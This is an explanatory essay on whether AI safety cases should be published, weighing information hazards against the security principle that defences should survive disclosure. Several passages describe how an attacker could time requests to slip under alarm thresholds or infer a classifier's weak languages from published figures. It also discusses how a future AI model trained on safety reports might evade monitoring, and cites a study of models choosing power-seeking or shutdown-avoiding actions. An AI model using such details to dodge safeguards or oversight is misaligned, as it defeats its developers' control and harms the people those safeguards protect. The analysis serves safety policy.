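# Should AI safety cases be published? Information hazards and the argument against relying on secrecy

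## What an AI safety case says and who might misuse it

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers have written them for decades. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have recently started writing safety cases or similar documents, and some publish redacted versions online. Whether they should publish them at all is disputed. To convince a careful reader, a developer has to explain how the system's defences work and where they fail, and that information could also help someone break them.

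### The parts of a safety case

Every safety case uses an argument to connect evidence to a claim. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept, for instance that a chatbot will not help a novice make a biological weapon. The evidence is typically test results and expert reports. The argument explains why that evidence is a good enough reason to believe the claim, and it is easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one sketch of a safety case on cyberattacks for putting evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack, without any reasoning to connect them.

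*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective must concern an outcome, so a developer cannot meet it by showing that it followed a standard or ran the newest tests. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the developer must show that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The sketch also includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and tools that people build around the model. Once progress uses up that margin, the developer must write a new case. Reviewers should presume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

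Usually, the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to whoever makes the decision, such as a board or a regulator. None of these steps requires the public to see it.

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Regulators elsewhere had mostly told companies which design rules to follow. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push companies to think through the safety of a whole system. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners believe in them and some critics warn of false assurance.

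Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for tending to write safety cases at the end of development, to show that testing found nothing bad enough to stop a release. Aerospace engineers build up a case from the first design decisions through to decommissioning. If AI developers acted on this criticism, their safety cases would have to cover much more of how they train their models, material they are especially reluctant to share.

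### Who writes them now

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its first risk report in February 2026. A risk report is a developer's periodic account of the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead. In practice, it is often a loose form of safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers sabotage by AI models, automated research, and known and novel chemical and biological weapons in about a hundred pages. It is loose because it covers the company's activities as a whole, while a strict safety case covers a single system. The section on sabotage is closest to the classic form, with numbered claims and evidence for each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, requires a new report every three to six months and a public version, which may be redacted.

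OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began using the term later. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a web post of 28 September 2026, offers early guidelines for what a case should contain. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. They include sign-off by senior leaders, a place for staff to record dissent, and monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the full list was worth aspiring to, but doubted that doing everything on it would give a company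 a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing safety cases as a process the company had already introduced. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since gone further. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports their proposal that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce such limits, but somebody would have to check the proof, and the companies would then probably no longer be the only ones deciding who may read it.

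### What a case contains

Much of the disagreement about publication is about particular kinds of content, which this section describes using four terms. A safeguard is any measure that stops people from misusing or stealing a model, or stops the model itself from acting harmfully. A classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

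The table below uses an invented safety case, with invented figures, for a chatbot that should not help a novice make a biological weapon.

| Kind of content | A line from the invented case |
|---|---|
| Top-level argument | "The chatbot could give a novice dangerous help, but our safeguards block nearly all of it, so the remaining risk is acceptable." |
| Threat model (who might do harm, and how) | "We assume one person with no laboratory training, a small budget and several months to spend." |
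| Capability test results | "With safeguards off, the model answered 70% of our virology questions correctly; human experts answered 40%." |
| Description of safeguards | "A classifier reads every request and every draft answer before the user sees anything." |
| Alarm thresholds | "Three blocked requests within 24 hours send an account to a human investigator." |
| Known weaknesses | "The classifier misses one dangerous request in twelve when the user writes in a language rare in its training data." |
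| Training details | "We removed 40,000 papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data." |
| Security controls for the weights | "Two members of staff must approve any copy of the weights." |

Some of these lines would help a hostile reader much more than others. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from the top-level argument, but if he knew the alarm threshold, he would know to stop after two blocked requests and wait a day. However, a reviewer cannot judge the top-level argument without the more sensitive lines further down, since a miss rate of one in twelve might be enough to make it fail.

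Anthropic's report contains counterparts to many of these. Its threat model for known weapons concerns individuals or small groups with modest resources, and it gives priority to pathogens that could start a pandemic. The capability results include a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and other groups had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet-only group an average of 25%. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker model, scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger protections at 2.8 times. Every plan still contained critical failures.

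A trial like this measures the quality of written plans, and Anthropic admits that it is hard to estimate from them how much help a real attacker would receive over months of work. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, scored 0.912 on a separate virology test, above that test's threshold of 0.8. Anthropic already felt unable to rule out the need for stronger protections when it released Opus 4, and it has since applied them to models of similar or greater general ability.

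The company then describes those protections: real-time classifiers, vetting of customers who get an exemption from them, and payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks. It also discloses that it has given less priority to another layer of monitoring, which searched past conversations for jailbreaks, because the results were not actionable enough. Reviewers hope for this kind of candour, but it might also help an attacker. An entry near the end of the contents list reads only "[Appendix redacted]", and is followed by an appendix on the security of the weights.

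Anthropic gives much less detail about safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4 and its other weaker models, arguing that these models are not capable enough to make catastrophe likely. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument. It rests mainly on test results, so a developer can publish it without revealing much about its safeguards. As models improve and become capable enough to be dangerous, the developer can no longer make this argument and has to show that its safeguards hold, which is difficult to do without describing them.

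### Four kinds of reader

Those who favour secrecy worry most about readers who want to misuse the model. These readers range from the lone novice in the invented case to the expert-backed teams that Anthropic considers under the heading of novel weapons. They would look for a way past the safeguards, so the details that matter most to them are known weaknesses, alarm thresholds, and what a classifier does and does not catch.

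Training details could help rival states and firms build a comparable model, and a description of the controls around the weights could help them steal one. Anthropic lists trade secrets and export-control law among its possible grounds for redaction. It adds in its risk report that defence against well-resourced attackers will matter more as models improve, because a thief could misuse a stolen model or give it harmful goals. However, Anthropic envisages in its policy that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

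Future AI systems could also learn from a published safety case, because developers train language models on enormous collections of text from the web. The invented case about weapons would matter little here, since it concerns human misuse, but a case about sabotage by the model itself could matter more. Anthropic's appendices on sabotage, for example, have entries for monitoring code changes and the company's internal use of its coding tool. A model that had learned such details in training might be better able to avoid detection if it attempted sabotage. According to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, researchers disagree widely about whether capable models will try to subvert the measures that restrain them. Anthropic expects that more capable models may be better at getting around tests and monitoring. This danger is more speculative than theft or misuse by people,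 but a developer cannot remove it just by filtering its own training data, because other developers may train on the same text.

Regulators, employees, academics and engineers at other companies would also read a safety case, to check the argument or improve it. AISI aimed to publish sketches of safety cases wherever possible so that anyone could inspect them and build on them. It said it was doing this in public partly because researchers disagreed so widely, and it wanted the sketches to be specific because holes are easier to find in a detailed argument. The criticism by Feakins and colleagues is an example of the benefit, since they worked from published sketches. The example is limited because AISI's programme concerned models more advanced than any that then existed, and a sketch of that sort reveals little about a defence in daily use. For more sensitive work, AISI planned to have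 people with different expertise inspect the material and to publish only the parts and lessons suitable for a wider audience.

### Hazardous information and open defences

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary for the case against publication in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard, in his definition, is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished many types, of which a few matter here:

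- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out.
- An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a dangerous fact that is already public, and so tells an attacker which of a thousand known things deserves his time.
- An enemy hazard arises when information makes an adversary stronger.

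A threat model could create an idea hazard or an attention hazard even if it contains no laboratory instructions. An information hazard is a risk, which the benefits of publication may or may not outweigh.

The argument for openness borrows older terms from security engineering. Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a defence works. The protection disappears once they find out, and the defender may not notice. Kerckhoffs's principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883, is that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except a replaceable key. The key is excepted because its owner can change it quickly after a leak, while replacing a whole design is slow and expensive.

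Other fields have had to decide how to handle this kind of knowledge. Computer security specialists practise coordinated disclosure, which means they report a weakness privately to whoever can fix it, then tell the public once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Biologists face a related problem with dual-use research, which has a good purpose but produces results that someone could also use to cause serious harm.

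There are three main positions on publishing AI safety cases. One is to withhold them from the public, because the details that make a case convincing may also help an attacker or a rival. Another is to publish them in full, because outsiders find mistakes that a developer misses and a good defence should still work once it is known. The third is to publish a redacted version and show the full one to regulators, staff or an outside body that reviews it and reports publicly.

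## The case for keeping safety arguments and safeguards secret

### Detection and what the target knows

Many safeguards detect harmful intent indirectly, through signs that usually accompany it, such as a run of blocked requests. They depend on the target not knowing which signs are monitored, because a person who finds out can often avoid those signs and continue the misuse.

A critic who had spent five years catching malicious advertisers, who buy ordinary advertising space to spread malware or scams, criticised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026 for revealing too much to adversaries. People who hunt these advertisers would never tell them how they spotted an advert, when staff escalated the case or how they shut it down. The critic complained that Anthropic's risk reports describe how the company gathers evidence of danger, escalates concerns and acts on them. Because the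 company keeps publishing new reports, an adversary would get regular updates.

The critic anticipated an appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle and accepted the principle for cryptography. An attacker who knows the whole design of a cipher with a 128-bit key still has to find the right key among about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A monitoring rule has no comparable protection once it is known. On this view, AI safeguards belong with fraud detection, counterintelligence and malware defence, where the defender's advantage comes from knowing something the other side does not. The critic wanted developers to share such material only with vetted organisations under enforceable confidentiality agreements, and conceded that this would somewhat reduce public accountability.

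The best reply is that much of what must stay secret about a detector is small and easy to change. A company can disclose that it counts blocked requests but keep the cutoff secret. If the cutoff leaks, the company can change it the same day, as it would a cryptographic key. Some of the material the critic objected to is not a detector setting. One example is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which a model meets if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Outsiders can use that threshold to see when the company has promised to take stronger measures. A would-be poisoner can't use it, though the critic was thinking of a future AI system that might.

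The reply is weaker for flaws that a developer cannot fix quickly, such as a classifier that misses requests in rare languages because of gaps in its training data. Until the developer retrains the classifier, hiding the gap may be the only protection. Even then, secrecy becomes less effective over time, because anyone with an account can send requests and see which ones get through. Experiments on real safeguards can show how fast this happens better than analogies can.

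The comparison with advertising also leaves out the purpose of a safety case. An AI developer writes one to persuade somebody, and that person needs to see the evidence, whereas an advertising company can sell adverts without persuading outsiders that its detection is good enough. The critic's argument is a good reason to keep detection methods from attackers, but not from a regulator.

### Harmless pieces that add up

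The mosaic argument is that even if a developer publishes only details that look harmless individually, a patient reader can combine them and learn something the developer meant to hide.

Figures that would not worry an editor individually can reveal a weakness when combined. Suppose a company reports in spring that its classifier misses 4% of dangerous test requests. In summer it reports that the classifier misses only 2% of those in English, and a technical appendix mentions that 80% of the test requests were in English. The English requests account for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 percentage points of the 4% overall, so the other 2.4 points must come from the remaining fifth of the requests. The classifier therefore misses 2.4 ÷ 0.2 = 12% of dangerous requests in other languages, six times the English rate, and an attacker who works this out knows to avoid English. Regular reports make such calculations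 easier because each one adds figures that a reader can compare with earlier ones.

In the best-known real case of this kind, staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). Until then, probably only four governments had known the mechanism, and each had decided not to reveal it. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a security elite, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the weapon.

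A developer cannot use the mosaic argument alone to decide which facts to withhold, because almost any fact could help an attacker when combined with others. The developer also needs to compare what an attacker could work out before and after a given release. It can ask a member of staff to play the attacker, read the draft alongside everything the company has already published, and see what follows. In the example above, cutting the 80% figure would hide the size of the weakness but not its existence, since an overall rate higher than the English rate already means that other languages do worse. To hide its existence, the company would also have to cut the English figure, which readers might want.

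This check covers only what the company knows to be public. It cannot account for details a former employee has let slip, or a rival's report on a similar classifier published a month later. The mosaic argument is therefore more persuasive for the industry as a whole, where nobody sees all the pieces, than for one company's document. The *Progressive* case is also partly evidence against secrecy, because four governments kept the whole design secret and a magazine's staff worked it out anyway.

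### The permanence of release

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review of how AI companies should share their research, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out that a company cannot take information back once it is out, and that trying to hide it again may make matters worse. A company that withholds information can still release it later, so it has a reason to wait when nobody is sure whether a disclosure will do harm.

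The permanence of publication is a good reason to wait, but it is less decisive than it looks, because waiting can also do irreversible harm. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that openness lets outside researchers find flaws, and if a developer releases a model with an unnoticed flaw in its safety case, it cannot undo any damage that follows. Some disclosed information also goes out of date. Knowledge of an alarm threshold is worthless once the company changes the threshold, while a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous for as long as the pathogen does. The argument from permanence is therefore strongest for threat models that contain real technical insight and weakest for facts about safeguards that the company replaces every few months.

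Permanence matters more when several people or companies hold the same secret, because then the least cautious of them decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five holders know something whose release would do more harm than good. All five want what is best for everyone, and each forms an honest opinion, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is a good idea. The chance that a given holder stays silent is 0.9, and the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. So there is a 41% chance that somebody publishes. In general, if each of *N* holders has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance of release is

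1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

which climbs towards certainty as *N* grows.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from a simple model in which each holder's estimate is the true value of publishing plus a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a lone holder wrongly judges publishing to be beneficial about 16% of the time. With four holders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about half. The harm arises because the holder with the most optimistic estimate determines whether the information is published, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

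An AI safety case normally has one owner, so the curse normally doesn't apply to it. With *N* = 1 the formula gives *p*, so a lone developer with a 10% chance of misjudging a release has a 10% chance of making a bad one. This is the ordinary risk of error, and it is a mistake to cite the curse as an argument against a single company publishing its own safety case.

The number of holders can grow, though, because companies build similar safeguards. A company that describes a weakness in its own classifier may also be describing a weakness in its rivals' classifiers. The five holders of that knowledge are then five companies, and the one most willing to disclose it decides for all of them. Wasil and colleagues use the unilateralist's curse in a related way. They argue that even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI are highly safety-conscious, the incautious 10% may be the most likely to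 build and release powerful models, and that indiscriminate sharing helps those groups most.

Inside a single company, everyone who has read the full version could leak it. If fifty employees and reviewers each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it for what they took to be good reasons, the chance of a leak would be about 39%. This is an argument for keeping the list of readers short, and it counts against giving reviewers a full version at least as much as against releasing a public one. The critic from the advertising industry saw this and objected to Anthropic's private version as well.

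Supporters of secrecy less often mention that the curse also works in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues show that when any one member of a group can block an initiative, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto, good initiatives are blocked too often. Redaction decisions may well take this form. Suppose the legal, security, policy, research and communications teams must all approve a paragraph, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to one that should be published. The company will then suppress that paragraph 41% of the time. Whether a developer publishes too much or too little depends on who can act alone, and in a cautious company it is often easier to stop a disclosure than to make one.

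Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought he should not. They concede that if people had always deferred to the group in such cases, it is not at all clear that history would have gone better. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that people in earlier centuries may have been so deferential that a little recklessness did them good. The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case for unilateral action on their concession.

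It is hard to tell whether the other pressures on AI companies lead them to disclose too much or too little. Wasil and colleagues note that publishing attracts investors and talented researchers, which gives companies an incentive to say too much. That incentive is strong for impressive results but presumably much weaker for a list of known weaknesses, which is the part of a safety case that attackers and reviewers both want most.

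Bostrom and colleagues propose remedies less drastic than silence. Holders can pool their evidence before anyone acts, though sharing the evidence may itself be the dangerous step. They can also require a larger estimated benefit before acting when they know that others hold the same secret. In one version of the model, the best policy is to act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the error with two holders, or 1 standard deviation with four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a later post, looks at holders who treat each other's behaviour as evidence. A company that sees four rivals keeping quiet about the same weakness has some reason to think they have good grounds for doing so. Holders can also hand the decision to a vote or an institution, as a group of scientific journals did when they agreed on screening procedures after two controversial biology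 papers. AI companies could similarly agree on which details none of them will publish, which would leave them free to publish the rest.

### Objections from industry

Legislators heard these arguments when California tried to make disclosure compulsory. Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, the 2024 bill *SB 1047*, would have required developers to publish a protocol describing how they managed catastrophic risks, and would have given the Attorney General access to an unredacted copy. The blogger thezvi considered transparency the main thing the bill added to existing law.

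Much of the opposition concerned other matters. In a coalition letter, CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, objected that the bill would make developers liable for harm done with models that other people had built on theirs. OpenAI passed on a congresswoman's warning that companies might leave California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, but it praised openness, arguing that access to model weights improves safety and security because transparency allows "flaws to be quickly identified and patched". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that regulation should rest on better evidence about where the technology was heading.

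The argument for secrecy became prominent in 2025, when industry groups used it against a narrower bill, SB 53. The July version required the largest developers to publish a protocol describing "in specific detail" how they tested for catastrophic risks, reduced those risks and protected unreleased weights. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed the objections before a hearing on 16 July. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned of "malicious actors who could exploit disclosed model weaknesses or mitigation gaps". The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade organisations called the required disclosures "far too specific" and asked for "a level of generality to protect models from exploitation and attack".

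The bill already allowed developers to redact what was necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They had to describe the character of each redaction, justify it, and keep the full text for five years. Chamber of Progress argued that even these descriptions could expose vulnerabilities, which is the mosaic argument applied to redactions. The argument has some merit, since "we have removed a paragraph on a flaw in our image classifier" would help an attacker. But the bill required such a description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer could have written something vaguer.

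It is unclear how much of the opposition was about security, because Chamber of Progress complained in the same passage that publication would erode developers' competitive edge and raise legal and reputational risks. These are real harms to a company but not risks to the public, and a company that wants to avoid them has a strong incentive to describe them as security concerns. The security argument may still be right, but because the motives are mixed, someone other than the developer should check the redactions.

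Legislators accepted much of the argument. By September the bill asked developers to describe how they approached each subject, rather than give "specific detail", and to provide summaries of risk assessments rather than full results. For models used only inside the company, developers would send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing the assessments. The office would have to keep the summaries confidential and restrict them to staff who needed to know.

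The trade associations still objected. In a joint letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) for its hearing on 11 September, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet wrote that, without "ironclad safeguards", the requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe". They feared that criminals or foreign adversaries would get into the state's files. The summaries would go to one government office in confidence, so the argument was no longer about publication. If that is too dangerous, the same worry applies to nearly every outside reviewer.

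In support, the associations quoted the expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto. The group distinguished general details about a model's risks, which developers can make public without undermining security, from "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities", which they should disclose carefully, after warning those who can fix them. The passage is a sensible guide to what belongs in a public version. The associations used it to oppose a confidential summary for a state agency, but it gives little reason to withhold one. They also argued that the law should exempt sensitive information instead of making developers justify each redaction. That would save work, but nobody outside the company would know that anything was missing.

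Anthropic, which supported the bill, replied in effect that the feared disclosures were already routine. It wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and many of its competitors were doing, and warned that without a legal duty companies might cut back their disclosures to compete. Several companies had freely chosen to publish at that level of detail, which answers the claim that doing so is reckless. It does not show that the disclosures were harmless, because nobody had measured their effect. In the September bill, the amendments that moved some documents out of public view also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Part of the evidence therefore became confidential without gaining an independent reader, a drawback that neither side dwelt on in its letter. The governor signed the bill later that month.

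### AI systems as readers

The critic from the advertising industry worried less about human readers than about future AI systems trained on published safety reports. The critic, who did not claim that any current model is an adversary, argued that a developer may not notice when one becomes so, and that by then years of reports would already be in the training data. A company that plans to stop publishing once models become dangerous would therefore have to recognise the danger in time.

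Text about AI in the training data can change how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, with 6.9 billion parameters each, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The versions differed only in what they read about AI:

- One read an ordinary selection of web text.
- One read the same selection after a filter had removed most of the discussion of AI.
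- One read the ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AI systems behaved badly.
- One read the ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AI systems faced similar temptations and behaved well.

The artificial documents made up about 1% of the training text. Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers wanted, and was usually tempting as a way to gain power or avoid shutdown. Some scenarios came from the same articles as the artificial documents. Others came from textbooks, and no artificial documents covered them.

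| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI affects what it does, and good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. Added bad examples made no difference on the textbook scenarios. The differences between models shrank but did not disappear after the kind of further training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Unexpectedly, the model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour throughout its training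 behaved better after this stage than the ordinary one, though adding such stories late in training did lasting harm.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about safety reports. The models were far smaller than those that companies sell, and they only chose between two written options rather than acting in the world. The study also tested a very large amount of text, five billion tokens, or one per cent of the main training text. A hundred-page report has perhaps 60,000 tokens, so this equals more than 80,000 such reports. A few companies publishing a few times a year will not come near that, even if commentators repeat every page.

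Tice and colleagues measured whether stories about AI make a model more inclined to behave badly. The critic feared instead that a model would learn specific facts about how developers watch it, and a model may need only a few documents for that. Tice and colleagues partly share this concern. They found that adding good examples was more effective than filtering, but they think filtering may still matter for detailed discussions of monitoring.

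Whether filtering works seems to depend on the same difference. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. In one version, they removed every training document that contained two or more terms from a list of suspicious ones, about 8% of the main collection. In another, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models were no worse at unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to reteach the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of related text, the filtered models resisted more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training.

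However, the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also seems less suited to changing behavioural tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general habits of behaviour. The drop from 45% to 31% in the experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that filtering may help with habits too, though less than good examples do.

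A company that filtered safety reports out of its training data could expect some success in keeping the details of its tests and monitoring from the model, because those details are precise knowledge. It could still use the model for safety research. O'Brien and colleagues propose that companies keep dangerous biological knowledge in a separate database that a model can consult only when working with trusted users, and a company could treat its safety reports the same way.

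The critic thought that developers were too poorly coordinated to filter public documents. That may be too pessimistic, since companies could agree to put the same line of text in every report so that filters could find it. Filters would still miss news stories and forum posts that describe a report in other words. Search is a harder problem, because a model that can browse the web can read a published report even if its developer left it out of the training data. Developers could prevent models from finding the precise details of tests and monitoring this way by keeping those details off the public web, and could still publish the rest of the safety case.

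## The case that safeguards should survive publication

Keeping a safeguard's details unpublished protects it only until somebody leaks them or works them out. Designers of military ciphers faced the same problem in the nineteenth century and concluded that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. That principle is still the main argument against relying on secrecy.

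### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and the key

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs distinguished a cipher that a few people use for a short exchange of letters from one that an army's commanders use indefinitely. He thought many ingenious schemes would do for the letters, but he set six requirements for the army's cipher. One is the principle now named after him, that the system must not need to be secret. Another is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

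Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the material parts of the system, such as tables, codebooks and machines. He opposed relying on it because, even if every clerk was honest, an army that gave the same codebook to many officers might lose a copy in any engagement. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Lerida and Mequinenza. Kerckhoffs wanted the French army to accept only a method that it could teach openly in its military schools and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. He also thought that officers would keep making mistakes that revealed the key until they learned how people break ciphers.

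The American mathematician Claude Shannon later built this assumption into the theory of ciphers. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He defined a secrecy system as a family of ways to scramble a message, from which the key selects one. The enemy knows the family and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. All the secrecy comes from this uncertainty about the key. If only one key is possible, anyone who knows the system can read the message.

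Codebreakers often do not know which system they are facing, but Shannon assumed that they do. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find out eventually. He also argued that doubt about the system can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker thinks a message could be in any of eight equally likely types of cipher, hiding the type multiplies the possibilities by eight, which is the same as adding three bits to the key. A designer with a 128-bit key could get the same benefit by using 131 bits and publishing the design.

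A good key has to stay hidden even from someone who observes the system in use, and a large number of possible keys does not guarantee that. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet Shannon estimated that about 30 intercepted letters of an English message are enough to work out what it says.

The key is the part kept secret because it is small as well as replaceable. Bellovin (2009), a computer security researcher, described cryptography as trading an insecure line for an insecure key, on the assumption that a few keys are easier to protect than many kilometres of wire. A design is much harder to guard, since everyone who builds or repairs the system needs to know it. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget the requirement that the key be replaceable. That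 requirement also causes the most trouble when people apply his principle to AI.

### An open competition and a secret cipher

The American government used an open process to replace its ageing Data Encryption Standard. NIST, the national standards institute, announced the project in January 1997 and in September asked for designs for an unclassified, publicly disclosed cipher. It accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and asked outside researchers to help analyse them (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999, *Status Report on the First Round*). After cryptographers had attacked the candidates, NIST chose five finalists and invited further attacks. In October 2000 it picked Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen (Jackson, 2000, *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard*). Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, in 2001.

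Everything about the candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard was public except the keys that users would later choose. Entrants had good reason to attack each other's designs, so a weak design was likely to fail before anyone depended on it. The American government could adopt a cipher by two foreigners because it did not have to take their word that the cipher was strong. However, *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid and Foti, 2021) describes a joint effort by government, industry and universities, and the process took almost four years from the announcement to the choice. AI companies replace their models and classifiers much more often than that.

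NXP, a chipmaker that was formerly part of Philips, took the opposite approach with the Mifare Classic, a contactless card for doors and public transport. London's Oyster card used it. NXP kept the card's cipher secret for 14 years, during which more than a billion units shipped. The cipher had a 48-bit key, which experts had considered too short for some time. Nohl, Evans and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), judged that the cards' security in practice had come mainly from the belief that the cipher was secret. Members of the team recovered it with modest equipment:

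1. They dissolved the plastic card in acetone, which took about half an hour and left the bare chip.
2. They polished away the chip's six layers one at a time and photographed each through an ordinary microscope.
3. They used software to identify the logic gates, the tiny circuits that do the chip's calculations. The chip had several thousand gates but only about 70 types, so the software could find every copy of a gate from one example.
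4. They looked for the 48-bit memory that the cipher had to contain, found it in one corner, and traced the wiring around it.
5. They recorded exchanges between a card and a reader to learn what the photographs could not show, such as the order in which the cipher took in the key and the card's number.

The recovered cipher's key was so short that an array of 64 programmable chips could try every possible key in under 50 minutes. The card's supposedly random numbers weakened it further, because they repeated every 0.6 seconds and restarted from the same point whenever the card powered up. An attacker who controlled the timing could therefore choose the number and look up the key in tables prepared in advance.

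The first results on the Mifare Classic's cipher came out at a hacker conference on 28 December 2007, according to *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008). These encouraged a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands, who then recovered the whole cipher without opening a chip. In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008) built a device for about €40 that impersonated a card. They changed single bits of what it sent and watched how the reader's replies changed. Eventually they could recover a key in less than a second after one or two attempts to authenticate with a reader, and they carried out their attacks on the London and Dutch transit systems. NXP asked a court to stop them from publishing, but the judge ruled against the company in July 2008, according to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*. Eight years later, *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis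 on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards Extended* (Meijer, 2016) still described the Mifare Classic as the most widely deployed contactless smart card in the world.

The comparison between the two cases is imperfect because the Mifare cipher had to be cheap. It used about 400 gates, while the smallest known version of AES needed 3,400, and cards with established ciphers cost at least twice as much. Openness would not have made room for a better cipher on the chip, but it might have removed the flaw in the random numbers. Nohl and colleagues found that the reset that caused the flaw was unnecessary and took up extra hardware, so a reviewer who spotted it could have made the card safer and cheaper.

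### From ciphers to software and AI

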